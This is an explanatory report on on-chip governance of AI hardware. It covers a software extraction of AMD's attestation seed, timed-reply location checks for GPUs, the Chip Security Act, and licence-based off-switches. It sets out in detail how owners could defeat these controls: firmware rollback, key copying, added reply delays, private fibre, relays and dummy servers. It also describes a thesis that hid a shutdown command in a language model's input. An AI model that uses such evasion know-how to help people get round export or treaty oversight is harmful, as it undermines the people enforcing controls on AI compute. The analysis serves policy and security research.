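AMD server chips keep the key out of main memory. Their security processor has its own internal memory and derives its signing keys from a 256-bit root seed fused into the silicon. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, nevertheless used software alone to extract that seed from a processor of the EPYC Milan generation, the first to support SEV-SNP.

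AMD had designed the seed to limit the damage from bugs in old firmware. An attacker who controls a server can usually reinstall an old version, take it over through a known flaw, and use it to sign reports. To make such reports recognisable, the chip gives each version of the firmware a different key. In simplified form, firmware with security version *v*, a number from 0 to 255, receives

H<sup>255−*v*</sup>(*s*)

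where *s* is the root seed and H is a hash function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Version 10 gets the seed after 245 rounds of hashing and version 11 gets it after 244. Someone who takes over version 10 can hash once more to get the value for version 9, but cannot undo a round to reach version 11. A verifier who insists on a key for the newest version should therefore be safe from reports signed by the old one.

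All of this depends on the seed *s* staying secret. Shen and Qin first exploited a flaw in how Milan's start-up code decrypts firmware, which let them run their own code on the security processor. They then found that AMD had protected the fuses holding the seed against reading but not properly against writing, which was enough to recover the seed. With it, they could compute the key for any firmware version and sign valid reports claiming that the processor was running the latest one.

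The attacker needs administrator control of the server and a way to rewrite the storage that holds its firmware. Server management tools can rewrite that storage, so the attacker doesn't need to open the case or use a laboratory. The server's owner would have this access from the first day.

AMD does not consider the result a new problem. Its *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first step as "a legacy attack that was previously mitigated in 2021" and says that it does not work on modern firmware. Shen and Qin reproduce a reply in which AMD says its internal expert saw no need to act on the second step, because it depends on the first. This reasoning works for an owner who keeps the firmware up to date. It is less convincing when the owner is the attacker, because Milan's start-up code cannot reject old firmware and is read-only, so no update can change that. The per-version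 keys were supposed to make going back to old firmware pointless, but doing so even once is worthwhile if it gives the attacker the seed.

Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack on one model of Milan processor and do not claim that later generations share the flaw. They did not try it with a GPU attached, but in principle a forged AMD report could take the host's place in a joint check, as the forged Intel report did.

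### Vouching for where the machine is

Because the memory encryption in existing processors cannot be repaired, defenders have focused on who can reach the machine. Chuang and colleagues describe two measures that services built on TEEs began to adopt after the disclosure. A service can require evidence that the processor is in a secure cloud facility. A stricter measure is to send secrets only to a whitelist of individual processors known to be in safe places.

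*Proof of Cloud* is a detailed version of the first approach. It adds evidence from a Trusted Platform Module certified by the cloud company and ties this evidence to the virtual machine's report, so that an attacker cannot combine a report from one machine with a certificate from another. Rezabek and colleagues built the scheme on Intel machines in Google's cloud and formally proved that it resists this attack.

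*TEE Anchor* proposes a scheme without the extra chip. An organisation signs a certificate for each of its processors' ID numbers, and the verifier compares that number with the one in the processor's attestation evidence. The comparison takes about five milliseconds. A key stolen from another machine fails this check, because the vendor's certificate links it to a processor that the organisation has not certified. Intel offers a similar scheme, and AMD can give a registered cloud provider a signing key that identifies the provider.

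This is a real improvement for cloud customers, because someone who attacks a server in a garage could no longer pass it off as part of a reputable company's data centre. TEE.fail demonstrated roughly that deception against services that accepted any machine with a valid report.

Certifying that a server is in a particular data centre does not help when the data centre's owner is the adversary. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", arguing that a provider that attacked its own machines would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. *TEE Anchor* also excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines. But a cloud company hiding a large training run from treaty inspectors could truthfully certify that a server is in its data centre, then forge the report by having its own technician attach a device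 to the memory.

The company's incentives would be different too. A provider loses business if customers find out it steals from them, but a customer that wants to evade a treaty may be paying the provider to help.

A regulator, rather than the owner, could keep the whitelist. That would remove the conflict of interest, but the list would record only each machine's location and condition at the last check. To know what had happened since, the regulator would need seals, cameras or repeated visits, and much of the assurance would then come from those. A whitelist also can't stop a smuggled server from computing if its owner never uses a service that checks the list.

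Vouching is more promising under the rental arrangement that Egan and Heim proposed. If the American host does not want to help its customers break the rules, its statements about its own machines are useful evidence.

### The GPU's own key

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an extraction of a device key from a data-centre GPU. The attacks on Nvidia's attestation have bypassed the key.

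*GPUBreach* (2026) uses Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, to gain read access to all of a GPU's memory. In one experiment, on a setup representing a desktop or workstation, the attacking program recovered another program's private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. Those keys were in ordinary GPU memory for less than a millisecond while the other program used them. The device key is stored in fuses on the chip, and the experiment did not expose it.

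Gu and colleagues found a different kind of leak in the H100. Some information about the commands passing between the driver and the GPU was unencrypted, and the time large transfers took revealed something about their size. They reported these problems to Nvidia. None of the leaks revealed the device key, and the study did not include physical attacks on it.

The three kinds of secret compare as follows:

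| Secret | Where it is | Published extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's provisioning certification key | In use, its data passes through encrypted main memory | By recording memory traffic (TEE.fail) |
| AMD's root seed | Fuses in the processor | By voltage faults in 2021; by software alone on Milan in 2026 |
| Nvidia's device key | Fuses in the GPU | None known |

Nvidia's key is probably harder to extract than Intel's. Its location puts it out of reach of a cheap device attached to the host's memory, and Nvidia's countermeasures against induced faults are a further obstacle.

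But AMD's seed was also in fuses, and researchers have extracted it twice. Shen and Qin recount the earlier attack, in which Robert Buhren and colleagues (2021) disturbed the security processor's voltage so that the processor skipped a signature check and loaded malicious firmware. This worked on three generations of AMD chips. The later attack relied on a missing write protection in a part of the processor that AMD doesn't publicly document. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes the fused secrets as "accessible to no software" but also reports that researchers obtained the seed with software. Nvidia makes much the same promise about its device key, and its security circuits are just as closed to outsiders.

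The lack of a published attack is only weak evidence that the key in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs is safe. Researchers have less reason to try extracting it because the GPUs are expensive to ruin and Nvidia's guarantee already excludes such attacks. A state laboratory that succeeded would have every reason to keep quiet. Still, university teams have repeatedly broken the security of Intel and AMD servers over several years, so the absence of a comparable result for Nvidia is some evidence in its favour, although there is little public evidence of how hard anyone has tried to extract the key.

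The first premise therefore fails for the host's report when the owner is the attacker. It is still unclear whether it holds for the GPU's own signature. A location check that times a GPU's signed replies does not need the host's report, but it depends completely on the device key.

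## Whether a chip can prove where it is

AI chips are closer to being able to prove their location than any other fact a regulator might want from them. Location is also simpler to report than the size of a training run, because each chip can report its own location independently. The second premise of on-chip governance, that a report shows what the verifier wants to know, is therefore most likely to hold for location.

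Smuggling gives regulators a strong reason to want proof of a chip's location. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, warns that such estimates are based on the ten or so schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Nobody knows whether 50 per cent or 90 per cent of smuggling goes undetected, so the true total could be twice what investigators have found or ten times as much.

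### Timing a signed reply

A GPU cannot sense where it is. It could pass on a position from a satellite receiver or a nearby network, but its owner controls both. The best-known way around this comes from IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), which Brass and Aarne wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They proposed that outside servers measure how long the chip takes to answer. These servers, called landmarks, stand at known places and belong to someone the regulator trusts. A check could run like this:

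1. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its device key, or with another key that the device key has certified, and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops its clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate.
4. The verifier converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance and compares the result with the place where the chip is supposed to be.

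Because the nonce is unpredictable, the owner can't prepare the signature in advance and send it early. And no signal travels faster than light. If *t* is the time between sending the nonce and receiving the reply, and *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* between landmark and chip must satisfy

*d* ≤ *c*·*t*/2

The verifier divides by two because the message has to go out and back. Suppose the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum covers about 300,000 kilometres per second, or 1,500 kilometres in that time, so the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 500 kilometres. The 500-kilometre limit is safe only if the whole route is ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, so a verifier who expects cheating should use the 750-kilometre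 limit.

Signing also takes time. If the chip spent 2 of the 5 milliseconds signing, only 3 were left for travel, so the chip is within 450 kilometres. But subtracting those 2 milliseconds is risky, because someone who found a way to sign faster could keep the chip up to 300 kilometres farther away without being detected.

Transformer gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,800 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a landmark there that received a valid reply within 10 milliseconds could rule out China with room to spare. This is much harder in Hanoi, which is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need to receive the signed reply in under a millisecond to confirm that the chip was on the Vietnamese side.

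Using several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must lie within the permitted distance of each one. IAPS estimates that these methods are precise to between 10 and 1,000 kilometres, which is often enough to identify a country but far too coarse to identify a building.

### What a late reply means

A chip's owner can easily delay its reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence". A fast reply proves that the signer is near, but a slow one proves very little, because the chip may be far away, its connection may be congested, or its owner may be delaying the reply.

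Landmarks for detecting chips smuggled to China are more useful near the chips' permitted location than in or near China. A smuggler could defeat landmarks near China by delaying every reply so that the chip seems farther away. Landmarks near the permitted location require a fast reply, so delay only makes the chip look suspicious. The United States also would not need China's cooperation to run this system.

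IAPS, crediting Heim with the idea, suggests that a sudden change in a chip's usual response time could show that someone has moved it. This might catch a careless smuggler, but a patient one could add a fixed delay when the chip is installed and remove the delay when the chip moves, so that the total response time stays the same. Network changes can also alter response times when nobody has moved the chip. A maximum response time is harder to cheat, because the added delay would make the replies too slow from the start.

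An attacker could also exploit the verifier's choice of speed in the formula. Ordinary internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits at busy junctions, so it is much slower than light in a straight fibre. Using typical internet speeds gives smaller and more useful circles, but IAPS warns that an adversary could then use dark fibre, which is installed cable that nobody is using, to get a faster connection than the verifier expects. For example, if replies from 1,500 kilometres away normally take 30 milliseconds but take 15 over a nearly straight private fibre, a verifier relying on the normal figures would place the chip only 750 kilometres away. Using the physical limit prevents this, but it requires landmarks closer to the data centres.

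A chip may also send no reply. An owner with physical control can cut the power or block the connection, and a cluster can train a model without a link to the public internet. Some lawful data centres are also kept offline for security reasons, and chips break or sit in storage. A missing reply is therefore a reason for a regulator to investigate, but it does not show that the chip is in China.

### Which chip, and whose

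A valid, fast reply proves that something holding the device key is near the landmark. If the owner has copied the key to another device, the landmark may be accurately measuring the distance to that device instead of the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel give this as their reason for wanting to recognise a GPU by its physical characteristics.

Relaying messages is a weaker attack than copying the key. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could forward the nonce to a chip in Shenzhen, but the landmark would keep timing until the signature came back. In a check on one particular chip, a relay therefore doesn't make that chip look closer than it is.

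A relay is more useful to an attacker when the verifier accepts a reply from any genuine chip. TEE.fail showed that a genuine Nvidia attestation from one computer could be passed off as another's, and the same trick could work on a location check that accepts any valid Nvidia signature. An operator could use a GPU lawfully located in Malaysia to answer for a server elsewhere. The remedy is a registry of each chip's identity, owner and intended location, which lets the landmark require a reply from a specific chip. IAPS recommends combining timed replies with such a registry, and expects the combination to make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state groups.

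Verifying a chip's location may not tell a regulator who benefits from the chip, which is the underlying concern of the export rules. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location is "only meaningful in context". For example, a Chinese company could rent computing time on a GPU in Singapore, and the GPU would correctly pass every location check. Such a check tests compliance fairly directly if the rule covers only where chips go, but if the rule is meant to keep certain developers from training large models, the regulator also needs to know who the data centre's customers are.

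### Satellites, inspectors and declarations

Satellite positioning is an alternative and can be accurate to within a few metres, but its signals often do not get through data centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. The larger problem is that the receiver accepts whatever signal it gets. IAPS says equipment costing as little as $200 can imitate the satellites' signals, and an owner can set it up beside the server without anyone interfering.

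Phones also find their position from nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi routers, and a server's internet address gives a rough idea of where it is. The owner can imitate or misreport these signals too. IAPS considers both kinds of method good enough for a company that is very worried about being caught, but unsuitable against anyone with a stronger incentive to cheat.

An inspector can see the machines and the building they are in, which a timed reply cannot show. But the "dummy servers" in the Super Micro case, if the allegation is true, show how an inspector could be misled. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for asking only for "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can rearrange the site before they arrive. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason. An inspector could also have each chip sign a nonce on the spot, which an empty server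 case could not do.

A declaration by the company is the cheapest option and gives the least independent evidence. Its main value is legal, since a false declaration may be easier to prosecute than a missing shipment. It is also limited by what the company knows. According to Feldgoise, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and an honest company at the start of that chain may not know where the chip ended up.

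| Method | Typical precision | How a dishonest owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 3 to 100 metres | Imitate the satellite signals |
| Phone masts and Wi-Fi | 50 to 500 metres | Imitate or misreport the surrounding network |
| Timed, signed replies | 10 to 1,000 kilometres | Copy the device key, or keep the chip offline |
| Physical inspection | The room the chip is in | Show dummies, or move chips between visits |
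| Company declaration | Whatever the company states | Lie, or sell to someone who does |

### CSET's assessment

The most thorough comparison is CSET's report of September 2026, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They assessed five families of methods: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes satellites, network surroundings and timed replies. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

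Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that every other method fell short on security and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips the two remaining methods would detect per dollar. Inspections never detected more than timed replies. Timed replies also scale better, because adding another chip to an automatic system costs much less than sending someone to inspect it. Because the result held under many different assumptions, it is a strong argument for timed replies as the first choice. But it comes from a model and shows only the methods' relative value, so timed replies could still miss most smuggled chips.

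CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial", which is less optimistic than some earlier estimates. In 2024, IAPS said a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer later reported another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks alone. Renting space on existing cloud servers, as a demonstration with H100s did, might reduce this. Even the higher figure is small compared with the billions of dollars' worth of servers in the Super Micro case, so cost is unlikely to be the deciding factor.

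CSET prefers one central system of timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up the leads it produces. The details of who runs it take up much of the advice:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, should at first let companies choose their own method. After a trial period it could require whichever methods had worked, or keep the choice open.
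- A single body should know where each chip is meant to be and report when it is somewhere else, even after several changes of owner. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.
- An independent operator certified by BIS should run the landmarks and the servers that collect their results, to avoid conflicts of interest.

The last recommendation addresses the risk that whoever runs a landmark could report a false time or position for it, which better cryptography would not prevent. A chip company running its own landmarks would also be checking up on its own customers.

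CSET expects location verification to help by giving BIS leads and by forcing smugglers to spend money on evading it. BIS now gets its leads from trade data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks abroad. Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling that location verification would deter "unknowable". In the report's summary, CSET warns of "significant shortcomings" that reduce the net value of the whole idea and have received "insufficient attention to date". It leaves policymakers to decide whether to go ahead.

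The claim that missing replies can give investigators a lead is much weaker than a claim to prove location, and it is easier to defend because a lead doesn't have to be right every time. If 50 chips from one reseller stop replying in the same week, an investigator has a reason to look into that reseller, even if an innocent explanation turns up later. The same evidence would be weak support for a treaty, where one side may have to accuse the other of cheating.

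### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Under the committee's text, as Rehman quotes it, the Commerce Department would have one year to start requiring a security mechanism, up from 180 days in the original bill. The requirement would also apply when someone re-exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted".

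The verification has to be reliable only "to the maximum extent practicable", and it has to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date the bill becomes law. These qualifications make it hard for industry to argue that the Act requires the impossible, but they also allow Commerce to accept a fairly weak mechanism if nothing better is ready. Because the duty applies when a chip is exported or changes hands, it would do little about chips already in China and staying there.

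The bill neither requires nor forbids mechanisms for disabling chips, though both sides have misdescribed it. Opponents warn of kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". But the language it quotes says that nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Nvidia could still add an off-switch by choice, and Congress could demand one in another law. Under this Act, a chip that failed its location check, or never took one, would go on computing at full speed.

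The bill gained support quickly at the end of 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including it and related chip measures in the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called this "a significant endorsement". The same day, Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). In May 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

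By 8 December the House's defence bill contained the Chip Security Act, which was not yet law, and two other export-control bills. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass all three within days.

### Proven or untested

The Center for AI Safety also calls location verification "proven technology". It argues that timed replies use security features already in advanced chips, and that Nvidia agrees it can provide location checks in software. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

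Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a co-sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia was less doubtful in private. In an interview that *MIT Technology Review* published on 12 November 2026, Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, said that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays the interview and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster is therefore the only source for the account, and he wants the bill to pass.

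The H100 already signs attestation reports, someone has demonstrated timed replies with it, and Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in. These are better evidence than Foster's recollection against the claim that location verification is "infeasible". Nvidia could very likely turn them into a working service.

The objection that location verification is untested is harder to dismiss, because a demonstration with a cooperative chip shows only that the messages and the arithmetic work. It does not test the method against an owner of 10,000 GPUs who has a private fibre line and wants to falsify the result. IAPS, which favours the technology, wrote that moderately and highly advanced adversaries could still manipulate it, and that several questions needed answers before such a system would be viable. It still thought the simpler task of showing that a chip is outside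 a restricted country was worth attempting as soon as possible.

Estimates of the time needed also differ. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates timed replies as highly feasible but estimates two to four years. It also questions whether the H100's defence against reinstalling old firmware is secure enough, and suggests that new chips could be necessary. If a location check were added by firmware update, an owner who could reinstall the previous version could remove it.

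A separate objection is that foreign customers may not trust chips that can be located. By August 2025, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over claims that it could track and disable its chips (Fortune, 2025). The industry fears that requiring tracking by law would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Timed replies reveal only a rough distance and do not expose the data on the chip, but a buyer who distrusts the American government may not be reassured by this or by a better technical design.

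### Nvidia's fleet software

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that Nvidia had built a feature to indicate which country its chips were operating in and had been demonstrating it privately. The feature would use the GPUs' confidential computing capabilities, and customers could install it as an optional software update.

The same month, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool to let customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could help prevent smuggling. According to Bot Mutiny, when *MIT Technology Review* asked the same question in October 2026, the company sent a statement calling the diversion of its products "insignificant" and "a drop in the bucket".

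Fleet Intelligence is evidence that Nvidia can collect location information from a large number of chips. It is poor evidence that the information would remain accurate if an owner tried to falsify it, because the product's users are the owners, who have no reason to deceive their own monitoring system. Smugglers would not install it. To track smuggled chips, an exporter would have to install the software before shipping them and make it difficult to remove, and the chips would have to keep responding after changing owners several times. The Act could lead Commerce to require some of this, but it would not make a chip stop working if it stopped responding.

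## Operating licences and off-switches

When a chip's owner ignores a location check, the chip can be stopped only if it does not work without permission, which is the third premise of on-chip governance.

A command that switches the chip off is the most obvious design, but it only works if it reaches the chip, and the owner controls every connection into the building. A smuggler can easily keep a chip's location secret, shield it from radio and cut it off from the internet, and Petrie points out that there is then no reliable way to send it an "off" signal.

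In a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) tried to hide a shutdown command in sentences that a language model on the chip would process as normal input. The sentences were detectable because their wording was statistically unusual, and the program that decoded them behaved differently from a model doing ordinary work, so an owner who suspected such a command could look for either sign.

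Most proposals therefore make stopping the default. The chip receives permission for a limited amount of work and halts when that runs out, unless it has received new permission. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go. If an owner cuts the chip off from the outside world, it can't receive new permission and stops once it has done the work already allowed.

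### One licence cycle

The embedded off-switch that Petrie proposed in September 2025 works like this:

1. A small circuit on the chip generates a nonce, in this case a random number of 128 bits.
2. The owner sends the nonce to the authoriser, which might be a regulator or a group of governments. Any route will do, including a storage device that someone carries by hand.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
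4. The circuit checks the signature with a public key built into it. If the signature is valid and the nonce matches, the circuit adds a set amount to a stored number called the usage allowance.
5. Each operation that the circuit controls reduces the allowance by one.
6. At zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work until another licence arrives.

The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so an owner gains nothing by restarting it. Reusing an old licence also fails, because the circuit now uses a new nonce. Petrie assumes 36 trillion earlier licences, roughly what a million chips with 10,000 of these circuits each would use in five years at two licences a day. Even then, the probability that a new nonce matches an old one is about 10<sup>−25</sup>.

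The countdown measures operations rather than days, so an idle chip that stays switched on keeps its allowance. An authoriser who stops issuing licences may therefore have to wait for this to take effect. Smaller allowances would shorten the wait but leave lawful owners more exposed to a broken connection. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

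### A lock that holds no secret

Attestation requires a private key in the chip because the chip signs the attestation. With a licence, the authoriser signs and the chip only checks the signature, so the chip needs just the public key, which anyone may read. An owner who recorded the chip's memory traffic, as in TEE.fail, or read out its fuses would learn nothing that helped to forge a licence.

The owner would instead have to change something, for example by replacing the public key, forcing the check to succeed, or disconnecting the circuit. Making hardware resist alteration is easier than making it also keep a secret from the person holding it. The third premise can therefore hold even if the first, about telling genuine reports from forgeries, fails.

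The disadvantage is that a random nonce does not identify the chip it came from. Suppose a company has permission to run 1,000 chips in Malaysia, ships them to China, and keeps forwarding their nonces to the authoriser. The licences would limit how much computing the chips could do, but the authoriser would not learn that the company had moved them.

Designers can tie a licence to one chip without giving the chip a secret. If the signed message includes the chip's ID number, the licence works only on that chip, so the number can be public. Petrie's earlier firmware design does this, and so does a variant of the 2025 design that builds each nonce from a circuit's ID and a counter. If inspectors found chips missing, a regulator could then stop licensing exactly those chips. It would still need timed replies or inspections to locate a chip.

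### A licence check in firmware

The quickest way to introduce licences would be a firmware update. RAND and CNAS described offline licensing in broad terms in January 2024. That April, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) set out the simplest version that existing chips might support.

Each licence in this design permits a set number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Every AI chip can count its cycles, and the count is a fair substitute for hours of use. Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week.

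The firmware accepts a licence only if it carries the right chip ID, a valid signature, and a licence number higher than any the chip has used before. For this to work, the chip must have three security features:

- It must refuse firmware that the manufacturer has not signed.
- It must refuse older signed firmware, from before the licence check existed.
- It must have some permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite, to record which licences it has used.

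Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three. Petrie could not tell how much of the protected memory was free, and guessed that it might be only tens or hundreds of bits. If so, each licence would have to cover more work so that the chip did not run out of space. Alternatively, the chip could keep no record and use a random number to request fresh permission at every start-up. Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version, and about a year until chips could be using it.

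A failure in any one of the three features defeats the lock. If the owner can reinstall old firmware, they can remove the licence check. The software attack on AMD's Milan processors similarly depended on old firmware that the chip could not reject. If the owner can restore an earlier copy of the memory, they can reuse a spent licence. An attacker with the manufacturer's signing key, or an employee willing to plant a back door, could produce approved firmware without a licence check. Petrie accepts that physical attacks would work too, but expects them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

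Owners also have to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could compel them to, or that sellers could make installation a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future purchases. These pressures work on lawful customers, but someone with smuggled H100s would leave the old firmware in place.

Petrie would use attestation to confirm that owners had installed the update and were using their licences instead of stockpiling them. Attestation requires the device key, so supervising the scheme partly depends on a secret, even though checking a licence does not.

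Supporters of firmware licensing have mostly made modest claims for it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes similar features, says they are "not intended to achieve perfect security" but should reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. CNAS recommended an early firmware licence as an extra precaution for exports that were going ahead anyway to risky places. By that standard the idea looks worthwhile, because a licence check that a good laboratory could defeat would still be a nuisance to a reseller. But firmware licensing would be a poor reason to approve sales that a government would otherwise have refused.

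### Ten thousand locks on one chip

The 2025 design is meant to remove the single points of failure. It has thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, and each one checks its own licences and keeps its own allowance.

Each block also does a small part of the chip's normal work, such as performing part of an addition or sending a data packet left or right based on the first bit of its address. Once the block's allowance runs out, it stops doing this work and the chip's results are no longer correct.

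Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. Researchers have built such circuits with about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows just under 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so for 10,000 blocks:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent

Petrie argues that the embedded design reverses the advantage attackers have against ordinary computer systems, where they need to find only one gap and the defender has to close them all. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks without damaging the logic that each one controls. Petrie would place the security transistors right beside that logic to make any alteration risky.

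A simple model shows how powerful this could be. Let *p* be the probability that an attacker defeats one block without doing damage, and suppose that success on one block has no bearing on success on another. The probability of defeating all *n* blocks is

*p*<sup>*n*</sup>

If an attacker has a probability *p* = 0.999 of defeating each lock, the attack would work on roughly one in 22,000 chips with *n* = 10,000 locks. On chips with a single lock, the same attacker would succeed 999 times out of 1,000.

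Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must get past every block, and in another that getting past most of them is enough. The difference matters because a partly working chip can still be valuable, and chipmakers already sell processors with some faulty cores switched off. If each locked block disabled only the circuitry around it, an attacker might settle for unlocking half the chip. Blocks that control shared paths, such as the routing of data, are therefore a better defence than blocks inside individual cores.

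| | Firmware design (2024) | Embedded design (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | In the chip's firmware | In thousands of separate circuits |
| Which chips could have it | H100s and similar chips, after an update | Future chips only |
| What stops the reuse of a licence | A stored record of used licences | A new nonce each time |
| Where the authoriser's public key is | In the firmware, so an update can replace it | Wired into the circuits permanently |
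| What one successful attack unlocks | The whole chip | One block, unless the others share the weakness |

### What the blocks have in common

The calculation above assumes that the blocks fail independently. But all ten thousand are copies of one circuit, so they share any mistake in its design. If an attacker could get one block to accept a badly formed licence, the same attack would probably work on all of them, and the chance of success would be close to *p* instead of *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

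Copies of the block on the same chip share a design and accept signatures from the same authoriser. They may also share a power supply, so a voltage disturbance could reach many of them at once. Petrie proposes that each block run its checks at a random moment, so that one well-timed disturbance would not disrupt every check, and that detectors reset the allowance when they sense an attempt.

Both the nonces and the random timing need a good source of random numbers. If an attacker could make that source repeat its output, a single old licence might work indefinitely. Petrie concedes that random number generators can be difficult to verify, and suggests combining several sources in each block.

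Some blocks could use an ID and a counter instead of random numbers. The counter needs memory that a block can write once and never erase, and about 2,000 bits would cover daily licences for five years. However, writing those bits takes a high voltage from outside the block, and an attacker might be able to interfere with that supply.

Owners also have reason to distrust random nonces, because a well-encrypted secret message looks like a random number too. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes of nonces in each cycle. Petrie estimates around 10 kilobytes, which fits a chip with closer to 1,000 blocks, and accepts that even this may worry people who run data centres with no outside connection. A counter would be more reassuring, because the owner could predict the next value and check that the chip was sending nothing else.

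To address shared weaknesses, Petrie mainly proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip, with different layouts and cryptography, so that a newly discovered flaw in one algorithm would not unlock them all. This seems right in principle, but some of the alternatives store secrets in the chip, which the main design was meant to avoid. One uses no cryptography and relies on 10,000 secret bits. Each licence contains 50 of them, so after 100 licences the owner could know up to half. Petrie would give every block a different secret, so that reading one secret would not unlock many blocks. More kinds of block would also mean more designs to test, and a fault in any of them could stop a lawful owner's chip.

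### Whether the blocks would stay small

Ansari doubts the 40,000-transistor budget because makers of smart cards and payment terminals have learned that protection takes up chip area, power and design effort. The arithmetic supports this doubt, since the signature check alone needs about 36,000 transistors. That leaves roughly 4,000 for the random number generator, the allowance counter, the part of the chip's work that the block does, and every defence.

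Part of the objection does not apply to the main design. Two of the protections Ansari lists, constant circuit timing and masking data with random values, mainly stop secrets from leaking, and a block that holds only a public key has no secrets. The block still needs detectors for induced faults and the duplicate counters that Petrie recommends so that one alteration is not enough to defeat it.

If these additions made each block ten times larger, 10,000 blocks would take up about 5 per cent of the chip. Designers would resent losing space that could hold more computing cores, but the design would still be possible. Using only 1,000 of the larger blocks would keep the share at 0.5 per cent, but with *p* still at 0.999, an attacker would unlock more than a third of the chips. Each block would have to be much harder to defeat to make up for the smaller number.

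### Designs and prototypes

The embedded off-switch is a paper design. Petrie takes the transistor counts from other researchers' published circuits and does not report simulating, fabricating or attacking a complete block. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a working prototype.

The nearest equivalent is the Princeton thesis, for which Forzani wrote an off-switch in the code that engineers use to specify and simulate circuits, and tested it with two small GPU designs. The off-switch recognised genuine commands, rejected repeated ones, and stopped or restored computing as intended. It took about 1,376 clock cycles to check a command, and Forzani estimates that it would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

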